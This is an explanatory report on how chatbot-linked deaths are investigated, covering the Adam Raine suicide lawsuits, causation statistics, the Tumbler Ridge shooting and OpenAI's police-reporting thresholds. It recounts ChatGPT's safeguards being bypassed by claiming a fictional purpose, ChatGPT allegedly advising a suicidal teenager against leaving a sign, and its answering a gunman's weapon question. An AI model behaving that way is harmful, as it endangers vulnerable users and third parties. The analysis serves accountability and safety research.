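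The misuse argument may matter in court, but it does little to prevent another death, because terms of use are unlikely to deter a suicidal teenager. An engineer would treat the success of the excuse about a fictional character as a fault to reproduce and fix. About three weeks after Adam died, Luca Cella Walker also got past ChatGPT's safeguard with an innocent-sounding explanation.

OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint included "selective portions" of Adam's chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The family, who had the strongest claim to privacy, therefore wanted more of the record to be public than OpenAI had proposed.

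### Where the case stands

By December 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. His parents' suit is now part of a much larger proceeding. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (November 2025) reported further cases alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological injuries. Two of the eight cases in the original request for coordination involved minors, Adam and a 17-year-old (Reason, 2026).

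A San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge was in place, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Adam's case and the one brought for Suzanne Adams's estate. In the latest reported step, in August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and warned them to avoid delay and duplicated work, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

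More cases are likely to join. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation, announced three new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI in two days. State attorneys general filed eight of them, which mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Those eight are in the states' own courts, so several judges may consider similar evidence.

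Coordination lets one group of lawyers compare many chat logs, much as a death-review committee would. But the logs come only from people who sued, so no one can use them to estimate how often ChatGPT harms its users.

### Three meanings of "cause"

The family and OpenAI could each be partly right, because people use "cause" to mean different things. Suppose someone would have found the sign Adam wanted to leave, and he would have received help and lived. ChatGPT's advice against leaving it would then be a but-for cause of his death. If he would have died anyway, but the conversations deepened his isolation, they could still be a contributory cause.

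Saying that a product raises the risk of death means that, across all its users, more die than would have died without it. This can be true even if nobody can identify a single user whose death the product caused.

The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, which is California's usual test for causation. A substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, which sounds like the "more than minimal" contribution that Molly Russell's coroner found. But California courts generally also require that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. A jury may therefore have to decide a harder question about causation than the coroner did.

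Evidence about a population helps settle one person's case only if the effect is large. If a product doubled its users' risk of suicide, about half of the suicides among them would be due to it. Some American courts have treated more than a doubling of risk as a sign that a product probably caused a particular person's injury. If the product raised the risk by 1%, only about one suicide in 101 would be due to it.

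Causation is easier to judge when the harm is physical. The parents of the woman who died after an epileptic seizure allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Investigators can compare the schedule with what she took, and doctors know that reducing epilepsy medication can bring on seizures. Investigators would still have to ask whether she would have cut the dose without ChatGPT. In a suicide, any effect the advice had on the death depends on how it affected the person's state of mind.

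### Reconstructing a person's state of mind

Suicide researchers use a method called a psychological autopsy for this. A team in Los Angeles developed it in the late 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. Investigators collect medical, school and police records, then ask relatives, friends and clinicians a structured set of questions about the person's health, relationships, recent losses and behaviour. Specialists then judge which factors were present. For research, investigators also study similar people who did not die by suicide, to see which factors are more common among those who did.

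The main weakness is that everyone interviewed knows that the person died by suicide. A parent looking for an explanation may remember an ordinary bad mood as a warning, or play down an argument. The interviewers usually know too, which can affect how they interpret the answers. These studies typically find a mental disorder in about 90% of people who died by suicide, but critics doubt that anyone can reliably diagnose a person they have never met.

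Relatives and friends also cannot report what the person hid from them. A chat log helps because the person wrote it at the time. Without Rottenberg's chat log, her family and friends would have given investigators a very incomplete account.

But the log can mislead investigators too. It may be by far the most detailed record of someone's last months, which can make the chatbot look more important than a friend whose conversations nobody recorded. The log also contains only what the person chose to write. If Adam told ChatGPT that people had ignored his requests for help, an investigator would need to ask those people what he had said and what they had noticed.

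A lawsuit is a bad setting for such interviews. OpenAI asked Adam's family for footage of his memorial services, a list of attendees, and a list of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the requests "despicable". An independent investigator would want to speak to some of the same people, but could do so confidentially and would not work for a company trying to avoid paying damages.

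### What the log can and cannot settle

A complete log can show when Adam first mentioned suicide, what ChatGPT replied, and which safeguards failed. It can also show changes over time, though these are harder to interpret. The family's lawyers say that after OpenAI relaxed its rules in February 2025, Adam's messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The new rules could have made him worse, or he could have been getting worse for other reasons and telling ChatGPT about it.

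OpenAI could partly separate these explanations by checking whether other users' conversations changed after the same date. The rule change would be a more likely explanation if thousands of similar users started writing more about self-harm that month, and something in Adam's own life would be more likely if they did not. Neither result would be conclusive about him, but either would be better evidence than one person's log.

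The log cannot show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently, or how the product affected other people. Someone who told ChatGPT about a suicide plan, called the crisis line it suggested and survived will not appear in a lawsuit or an inquest. An investigator who reads only the logs of people who died can therefore find faults in the product's replies but cannot tell whether it helped to save other lives.

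### How many users would die anyway

A rough calculation shows why individual deaths cannot reveal a product's overall effect. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on its users and they died at that rate, the expected number of deaths would be:

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year, or about 2,000 a week.

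Some of these people would have used ChatGPT in their last days, and some would have told it how they felt. We therefore can't tell from the lawsuits so far whether ChatGPT raises the overall suicide risk, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose that ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%. About 1,080 more people would die each year, or roughly three a day, and nobody could identify the extra deaths by examining individual cases. If ChatGPT instead lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about as many deaths, and nobody could identify the survivors either.

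The calculation assumes that the same 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT all year and that their suicide rate matches the world's. The second assumption is probably wrong. Young children very rarely die by suicide and are not supposed to use ChatGPT, so the rate among users could be higher than the world's. Rates also differ greatly between countries and between men and women, and official statistics miss some suicides.

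The calculation also treats the effect as equal for all users. A 1% average increase could instead come from a large increase among a few vulnerable users and no change for everyone else. Researchers could detect that more easily if they studied those vulnerable users.

The study size researchers would need depends heavily on the size of the effect. The table gives approximate study sizes for comparing chatbot users with non-users over one year, using the same rate of 9 per 100,000. These estimates assume that the groups are otherwise identical and that researchers want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

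| Increase in suicide risk among users | People needed in each group | Expected suicides among the non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.75 billion | 158,000 |
| 10% | 18 million | 1,650 |
| 50% | 880,000 | 80 |
| 100% | 270,000 | 25 |

Researchers could realistically detect a doubling of the risk in a country with good national health records, if they knew who used chatbots. To detect a 1% increase, they would need more users than ChatGPT has. Even a very large study could mislead if chatbot users differed from non-users in other ways, for example if they were lonelier.

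As of December 2026, no study appears to have compared suicide deaths among chatbot users with those among similar non-users. Researchers have mostly tested chatbots' replies. On the day Adam's parents sued, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answered questions about suicide. Fortune reported that the study found a need for "further refinement" in all three. Such tests can find bad replies, but they do not measure how often people who receive those replies die.

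A more practical study would compare the logs of users who died with the logs of equally distressed users who lived. A particular failure would deserve urgent attention if it were much more common among those who died, but would be a weaker explanation for the deaths if it were equally common in both groups. An independent research body could match OpenAI's logs with governments' death records without giving either side the other's full data.

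### How vaccine and drug safety bodies judge a death

Millions of people take the same vaccines and medicines, and some fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence. Safety bodies therefore ask separately whether a product caused a particular death and whether it raises the risk of death.

The World Health Organization has a standard procedure for judging whether a vaccine caused harm in a single case. Reviewers first confirm the diagnosis. They then ask whether there is strong evidence of another cause, whether the vaccine is already known to cause this kind of harm, and whether the timing fits. They classify the case as consistent with a causal link, inconsistent with one, indeterminate, or unclassifiable because information is missing.

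By those standards, Adam's death would probably be classified as indeterminate. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having contributed, and reviewers could infer from the log how it might have done so. But he reportedly had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and no population study has established whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. For drugs, reviewers also check whether a symptom stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they resumed it, but they cannot do this after a death.

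Safety bodies use individual reports mainly to spot possible dangers, so they don't require proof of cause. In 1999, American health officials recommended suspending a new rotavirus vaccine after about 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants. Larger studies then confirmed the link. The early reports stood out because the condition was rare and tended to follow soon after a dose. Fifteen suicides among ChatGPT's users would not stand out in the same way, because suicide is much more common and people use ChatGPT continually.

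Antidepressants are a closer comparison. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a warning that the drugs could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. The agency had combined trials of more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those who took an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The evidence was persuasive because the trials assigned treatment at random, so the patients' earlier problems could not easily explain the difference.

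AI developers already test other features this way, and they could use the same approach for some safeguards. When OpenAI is unsure which of two crisis messages works better, it could show each to a random half of users and compare how many then contact a crisis line or another person. This would be ethical only if neither message was known to be worse and independent reviewers could stop the trial early.

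### Whether to fix a failed safeguard without proof of cause

There is a strong case for fixing a fault before anyone has proved that it caused a death. Developers decide for themselves what their safeguards should prevent, so a failure recorded in the logs is evidence that the product did not work as intended. The same fault may reach millions of people. If developers waited for population studies, many users could die before the results arrived, and the studies might never detect a small effect.

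Investigators and companies in other fields already act on safety concerns without needing a finding that those concerns contributed to a death. A coroner in England can write a Prevention of Future Deaths report without finding that the concern it raises contributed to the death. Uber changed its software long before the National Transportation Safety Board ruled on the cause of the Tempe crash.

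The main argument against acting early is that a fix can do harm. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide would give no dangerous information, but it would cut off people who found it helpful and might have taken its advice to call someone. Stricter refusals could send others to a product with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's claim that Adam also got information from another AI system makes that a realistic concern.

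After the FDA publicised the risk, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants to young people. Some researchers found signs that suicide attempts then increased, although others dispute their measure of attempts. The warning was well founded, but it may have left some patients with untreated depression, which is also dangerous.

Developers could also concentrate on the wrong faults, because the failures in a highly publicised log are not necessarily the ones that most affect whether users survive. If OpenAI devoted its safety team to blocking the exact excuse Adam used, it might neglect a less dramatic pattern that affected far more people, such as a chatbot slowly replacing someone's friends.

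How much proof a developer needs before making a fix should therefore depend on how much harm the fix could do. If a chatbot gives out dangerous information after a user invents a simple excuse, the developer should fix that immediately. Some novelists will get less helpful answers, but that is a minor harm. The same applies to human review of messages that the software has flagged with very high confidence, as long as the reviewers are trained and the company limits who can read the messages.

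Ending conversations automatically, contacting parents about every mention of suicide, or banning all teenagers could each hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. A developer may still be right to do these things, but it should introduce them in stages and measure the results. That would also answer part of the causal question, because the developer could compare people who received a safeguard early with those who received it later.

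### What the companies changed after the lawsuits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier suit against another chatbot developer, concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October.

In May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed, according to Mondaq. Bloomberg Law reported that the judge also rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. This early ruling did not decide whether Character.AI had contributed to Sewell's death.

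Both companies announced changes after families sued:

| When | Change | Connection with lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced crisis-line messages and stricter content limits for minors | Garcia sued the same month |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers | Families in Texas had sued days earlier |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | Adam's parents had demanded them in August |
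| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped under-18s having open-ended chats with its characters | Several families' suits were pending |
| January 2026 | OpenAI began widely estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT | Adam's parents had demanded age verification |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Several suits blamed that model |
| May 2026 | OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact for adults | Suits over adults' deaths were pending |

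The link is clearest for parental controls. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI announced them after Adam's parents sued, and the parents had specifically asked for them. But by late 2025 both companies were also under pressure from an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and from new laws that several states were considering.

The removal of GPT-4o is harder to attribute to the lawsuits. OpenAI had tried to replace the model in August 2025, before Adam's parents sued, then restored it for paying customers after many complained. When OpenAI finally removed it from ChatGPT, the company said very few people still chose it. The lawsuits may have made the decision easier, but OpenAI had its own reasons to drop an old model. The complaints also show that a developer can face pressure to keep a model that other people consider dangerous.

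OpenAI did not do everything the family asked. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the suit seeks mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors, and a requirement that ChatGPT automatically end conversations in which users discuss suicide methods. Edelson PC also asked the court to order quarterly checks by an independent monitor. These checks would do the most to show outsiders whether the other changes worked. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, does not mention a monitor.

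### Whether the changes work

The public evidence is mostly about replies and adoption. OpenAI's tests of its default model, described earlier, show a large improvement during 2025 in difficult conversations about self-harm. In its February update, the company said it had also developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These address the weakness Adam's lawyers had identified and are probably the most relevant technical change. But tests can show improvement only in the conversations the testers thought of.

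OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls but gave no numbers. Even a high adoption rate wouldn't show whether the controls work, because the parents who switch them on may be the ones who were already attentive. To judge the alerts, outsiders would need to know how many the company sent, how many were false alarms, how quickly parents saw them, what happened next, and how often the software missed a teenager in serious danger.

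Adam's case shows why the missed cases matter. The software gave his final photograph a score of zero, so an alert that relied on it would never have gone out. An alert triggered by one of the messages scored above 90% could have reached his parents while he was alive.

Character.AI's restriction on minors should have reduced their long conversations with characters on its service, provided it identified their ages correctly. Whether it made teenagers safer depends on what they did instead. Some may have talked more to friends, and others may have lied about their age or moved to another app. The company would record fewer teenage users in each case, so a drop in that number wouldn't show whether teenagers were safer.

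Nobody has published evidence that any of these changes reduced suicides. Given the background-rate calculation, a developer could not reasonably promise such evidence within a year or two. It could publish intermediate results, such as how often flagged users contacted a crisis line or how often the same excuse still got past a safeguard. Those results would let outsiders see whether a safeguard worked as designed, though they would not prove that fewer people died.

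### What settlements leave unpublished

Garcia's case settled in January 2026, ending the best early chance for a jury to examine a chatbot's role in a suicide. According to Mondaq, the court had not reached the merits of her claims, and had left open whether the chatbot was legally a "product". That status matters because strict product liability can make a company responsible for a defective product even if nobody was careless. The question may come up again in California, where Adam's parents are also making strict product liability claims.

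The public also did not get the evidence a trial would have produced. Engineers could have testified about which safeguards the company had considered and rejected. Experts for both sides could have tested each other's claims about what contributed to Sewell's death. Other developers could have read the testimony and looked for the same faults in their own products. Instead they have the complaint, the company's public statements and an early ruling that assumed the family's allegations were true, as courts must at that stage.

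Settling can still be the right choice for a family. A trial might take years, the family might lose, and the company's lawyers could question parents about their child's illness, their marriage and what they failed to notice. Parents have no duty to go through a trial so that AI developers can learn from it.

A settlement can keep the payment private and still disclose what matters for safety, such as a description of the fault, the changes the company agreed to make and a date by which an outsider would check them. The family could keep the chat log private. Companies will resist anything that resembles an admission, but they could agree to publish the changes while still denying that their product caused the death.

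State attorneys general are better placed to insist on this. They sue on behalf of the public, usually announce the terms when they settle, and can require a company to change its conduct as well as pay. They can also keep checking for years whether the company complies, which a bereaved family should not have to do. It is not yet known whether the eight states suing OpenAI will do any of this.

Character.AI has gone bankrupt, and its service has a new owner. Its settlements with families may have included promises about its chatbots, or only money. Because the terms are secret, users cannot tell whether the company made any such promises or whether the new owner has to keep them.

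## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and what OpenAI knew beforehand

Eight months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, staff at OpenAI read the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and argued about whether to call the police. The company banned her account but did not report her. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for alerting police, but no independent body has established how the company reached its original decision or whether the new criteria work better.

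### From the ban to the shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, then 17, who over several days had described scenarios involving gun violence. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI later said her activity had not met its threshold for a report, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

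Van Rootselaar also used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI tells banned users how to start using ChatGPT again, according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*.

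On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and an education assistant at her former school, and finally herself. More than two dozen other people were hurt.

An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. American prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the shooting, and they say he discussed preparations with Van Rootselaar that began in November 2025. If she had no definite plan in June, OpenAI's leaders may have applied their threshold correctly. The fault would then lie in the rule, which left few options between banning an account and calling the police. For example, OpenAI could not yet alert a teenager's parents, because it did not introduce parental controls until September 2025.

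### How the decision became public

OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days after the shooting, according to Mother Jones (2026). The public learned of the staff debate later that month, when people familiar with it spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Police who received the account from OpenAI might not have learned that employees had wanted to report it.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and asked for its "escalation thresholds" (National Post, *Minister to meet with OpenAI about Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). After the meeting on February 24, he complained that OpenAI had offered no "substantial new safety measures" (CFJC Today, *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*, 2026). The justice minister threatened to legislate unless the company changed quickly (BetaKit, *OpenAI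 says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*).

O'Leary sent the government a list of commitments two days after the meeting. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under its current rules. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the changes "cold comfort" for those affected, The Logic reported.

In early March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to report them to the RCMP (Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). This was probably the most useful of the government's demands, because the review could have identified other dangerous users whom OpenAI had already banned and stopped watching. It is unclear how many old cases the company reopened or what it found.

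### What OpenAI changed, and when

| Date | OpenAI's rule or commitment |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Report a user only if there is a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others |
| August 2025 | Published summary: a small team reviews users who plan to harm others and "may" refer imminent threats to police. OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases |
| Some months before February 26, 2026 | Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI may refer a user who has not mentioned a target, means and timing |
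| February 26, 2026 | Commitments to set up a direct contact for Canadian police, detect returning users better and periodically check the thresholds at which software flags an account |
| April 28, 2026 | Published rules: reviewers assess the most serious cases with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies police of imminent and credible risks |
| October 30, 2026 | ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and be able to end chats that fixate on violence. OpenAI will publish a safety report every six months |

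The most important change appears to have come before the political pressure. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", though she gave no date. Van Rootselaar's account would have met the new criteria. If they were in use before the shooting, OpenAI had not applied them to the accounts it had banned under the old ones.

The wording has also become firmer. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" an imminent threat, whereas OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says "we notify law enforcement". The newer wording still includes "imminent", so much depends on how staff interpret that word, and OpenAI has not published the structured criteria they use.

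The October changes mainly affect how ChatGPT responds to users, not whom OpenAI reports to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the limits on describing past attacks apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. ChatGPT had reportedly told Van Rootselaar about several earlier school shootings, so these limits could address part of what happened. They will also make ChatGPT less useful to students and journalists, who can find much of the same information elsewhere.

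### Evidence that no phone contains

Police could find Luca Cella Walker's conversation on his phone, and the conversation showed how a safeguard had failed. Van Rootselaar's phone could at most show what she and ChatGPT had written. It would not show that OpenAI's software had flagged her, that staff had argued about her, or why their leaders had decided not to report her.

To understand that decision, an investigator would need the following:

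- the messages the software flagged, and how serious it rated them
- the messages the reviewers read, since they may have seen only part of the log
- the reviewers' notes and recommendations
- the exact criteria in force in June 2025
- the names of those who made the final decision, and the reasons they gave then
- what OpenAI did about other accounts with similar messages

The last item would help show whether this was one bad judgment or a policy. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If that is true, the company had set its threshold partly to limit the number of reports. If staff had routinely reported similar users, the decision would look more like an individual mistake.

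People involved in the decision now have strong reasons to remember it differently. Thirty lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's public relations and policy officials overruled its safety team, and that the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision. The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but may not have direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved (Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, but he does not say who made the decision in the remarks Bond quotes.

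Notes written in June 2025 would be better evidence than anyone's memory. OpenAI could try to withhold some of them, because American law protects confidential legal advice and the company's lawyers may have been involved. It would still have to let the employees who reviewed the account testify about the facts.

By November 2026 journalists were quoting ChatGPT's replies to Van Rootselaar, as in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026). In December the judge ordered court papers quoting the conversations to be unsealed, which will probably tell the public more about them. These records can help developers improve a chatbot's replies, but they are much less useful for improving a company's decisions about whom to report.

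### Which investigators could get it

The RCMP is examining Van Rootselaar's devices and online activity. Its main tasks are to explain the attack and find anyone who helped, not to review OpenAI's reporting rules. OpenAI voluntarily gave the RCMP information on both accounts. If the police wanted internal records that OpenAI refused to hand over, they would probably need help from the American authorities.

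A coroner in British Columbia can hold an inquest with a jury, which may recommend changes but cannot find anyone legally responsible. A public inquiry could examine the police, the school and the health service as well as OpenAI. Either could summon witnesses within Canada, but could not force an employee in San Francisco to testify without an American court's help. As of December 2026, no coroner or public inquiry was publicly known to have made findings or recommendations about OpenAI's decision.

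Canada's federal privacy commissioner enforces a law that lets companies disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require them to. The commissioner could answer the narrower question of whether this covers a user who seems dangerous but has no immediate plan, which would help every developer. No such finding on this case was publicly known either.

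The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with severe injuries, first sued OpenAI in British Columbia, according to The Canadian Press' *Family sues OpenAI over mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026). In April 2026 the families of seven victims, including Gebala, sued in California. iPhone in Canada's *Tumbler Ridge Families Sue OpenAI in California Over Shooter Warnings* (2026) explains that British Columbia caps damages for pain and suffering at around C$470,000 and does not let the estates of murdered children sue for damages. Suing in California also gives the families a better chance of obtaining OpenAI's internal messages and questioning its staff under oath.

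British Columbia's government also sued there in September. By December, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable. Lee describes the province's case as a "years-long bet on an untested duty of care". The closest precedent may be a 1976 ruling by California's highest court that a therapist who knows a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI can argue that it is not a therapist, and that Van Rootselaar may not have named a victim.

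### The Florida State University shooting

OpenAI already knew of a mass shooting by a suspected ChatGPT user when it decided not to report Van Rootselaar. A gunman had killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI said it learned of the attack later that month, identified an account it believed belonged to the suspect, and gave the information to police. The staff debate about Van Rootselaar took place about two months later. There is no public evidence that OpenAI changed its reporting threshold during that time.

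The apparent fault in Florida was in ChatGPT's replies. The local television station WCTV obtained the alleged gunman's conversations from prosecutors. Mother Jones recounts that he had written about suicide, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union would be busiest. Minutes before the shooting, ChatGPT answered a question about how to operate a gun. A developer can learn a lot from that log without knowing about any internal debate, because the developer can use it to test whether the newest model detects the connection between the questions.

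Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. In June the state sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers. A separate criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting was still open in September, according to Bond.

Florida can demand records from an American company much more easily than Canada can. But a criminal investigation is a poor way to spread safety lessons, because prosecutors usually keep evidence confidential unless they bring charges. OpenAI's employees also have good reason to say as little as possible.

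### What a lower threshold costs

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not say how many led to arrests, how many were false alarms, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

Very few people commit mass shootings, so even an accurate system would mostly report people who were never going to attack anyone. Suppose that 100 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would carry out a serious attack in the next year, and that OpenAI reported 90 of them. The table shows what would happen if it also reported a tiny share of everyone else. The figure of 100 is invented, but any small number would give a similar pattern.

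| Share of harmless users wrongly reported | Harmless people reported | Share of all reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 99.9% |

At its recent rate, OpenAI would report about 800 people a year, or one user in 1.5 million. So it cannot be wrongly reporting many users, but it may be missing many dangerous ones. If thousands of accounts resembled Van Rootselaar's, as the families' lawyers suggest, it is hard to see how the new rules could cover her account and still produce so few reports.

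A report can also be worthwhile even if the person would never have killed anyone. In one case, OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described to ChatGPT plans to murder his former girlfriend. She told police that he had been harassing her since their breakup. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to aggravated stalking and two other felonies and received eight years' probation, according to *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of an American news report.

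A Brazilian case that Rijo describes is harder to judge. The authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI reported conversations in which he had allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. An officer in the Florida case also saw only the user's side. Without the replies, police cannot tell whether ChatGPT discouraged a plan or helped to develop it. OpenAI should include the replies in its reports, especially because they could reveal a fault in its own product.

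A visit from the police can frighten or endanger someone who is mentally ill. Michael German, a former FBI agent who campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms", and that police do not always react properly to genuine warnings. It would often be better to send reports to a specialist threat assessment team, which can talk to the person's school, family and doctors, while OpenAI's reviewers usually know only what the user has typed.

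Some people may also stop asking a chatbot for help if they fear it will report them. For example, obsessive-compulsive disorder can cause unwanted thoughts about hurting others in people who are horrified by these thoughts and do not intend to act on them. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases, which should reassure some users, but it cannot always separate these cases from threats to others because many mass attackers are also suicidal. Nobody appears to have measured how many users the referral policy has deterred.

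These drawbacks are a reason to report selectively, not to ignore threats. They also support the argument for openness in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026). People can better judge the risk of confiding in ChatGPT if they know what OpenAI reports and how often its reports are wrong.

### Nobody outside has checked

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for users' data and the number of reports the company made to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation (126,597 in the first half of 2026). It does not give the number of threats of violence that OpenAI reported to police. The company has promised to publish its first safety report, covering July to December 2026, in early 2027, but has not committed to including particular statistics.

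A count of referrals would not be enough. It would have left out Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI's leaders declined to report her account after its reviewers looked at it. An outside auditor should therefore read a random sample of the cases OpenAI declined to report and check whether any of those users later hurt someone. The auditor should also look for accounts the software never flagged. Business accounts may be a particular weakness, because Mother Jones reports that their contracts largely keep AI companies from looking at the conversations.

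Some evidence suggests that the problem persists. In May 2026 OpenAI employees were raising concerns about failures to alert police to planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether those failures happened under the old criteria or the new ones. A Mother Jones (2026) reporter who tested ChatGPT's safeguards that month got practical training advice that the chatbot arguably should have refused to give. Such tests cannot show whether OpenAI's staff would have reported a real user, because they examine only the chatbot's replies.

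### What a full inquiry would add

OpenAI sent its commitments to the Canadian government 16 days after the shooting. By comparison, the public inquiry into the 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia took almost three years to publish its 130 recommendations. If OpenAI had waited that long to revise its criteria, it might not have reported the Florida man, and his former girlfriend might have been in greater danger.

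But acting quickly also meant that OpenAI decided for itself what it had done wrong. The leak was about the decision not to call the police, so ministers and the company focused on the reporting threshold. An inquiry could have found that the second account or ChatGPT's replies mattered more. It could also have found that the new criteria were too broad. A company that has just faced public anger over one missed threat has a strong incentive to report too many people, and those it reports wrongly are unlikely to get ministers' attention.

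An inquiry would also have to consider what the police would have done with a warning. British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This causal claim is uncertain. Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health. They had seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. The RCMP said in February that the main weapon at the school was not one it had seized, but a court filing reported in November alleges that police had returned a gun she later used.

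A report from OpenAI might have persuaded the police to keep the guns, or they might have added it to an already long file without acting on it. The province has a financial interest in the answer because it is suing OpenAI, and its own health services had treated Van Rootselaar. Any inquiry should therefore be independent of both the province and OpenAI.

OpenAI could use its new criteria now and still let an independent investigator test them against its records from June 2025. Uber fixed its software within months of the Tempe crash, and the NTSB still investigated the cause and published its findings. OpenAI would need to keep the June 2025 records in full, including the notes of the employees who wanted to call the police.

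## Laws that make developers report deaths, and proposals for an investigating body

If a user dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, none of the three American state laws on reporting AI safety incidents requires the developer to report the death. The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models probably do, but only if the developer learns of the death and suspects that its product contributed to it.

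| Law | When it applies | Must the developer report the suicide? | Deadline for incidents it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | No | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with yearly audits from 2028 | No | 72 hours |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Yearly reports from July 2027 | No. It reports how often it showed crisis messages | Yearly |
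| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In practice from December 2027 | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk, and most do not | 10 days for a death |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Probably, if it suspects a causal link | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

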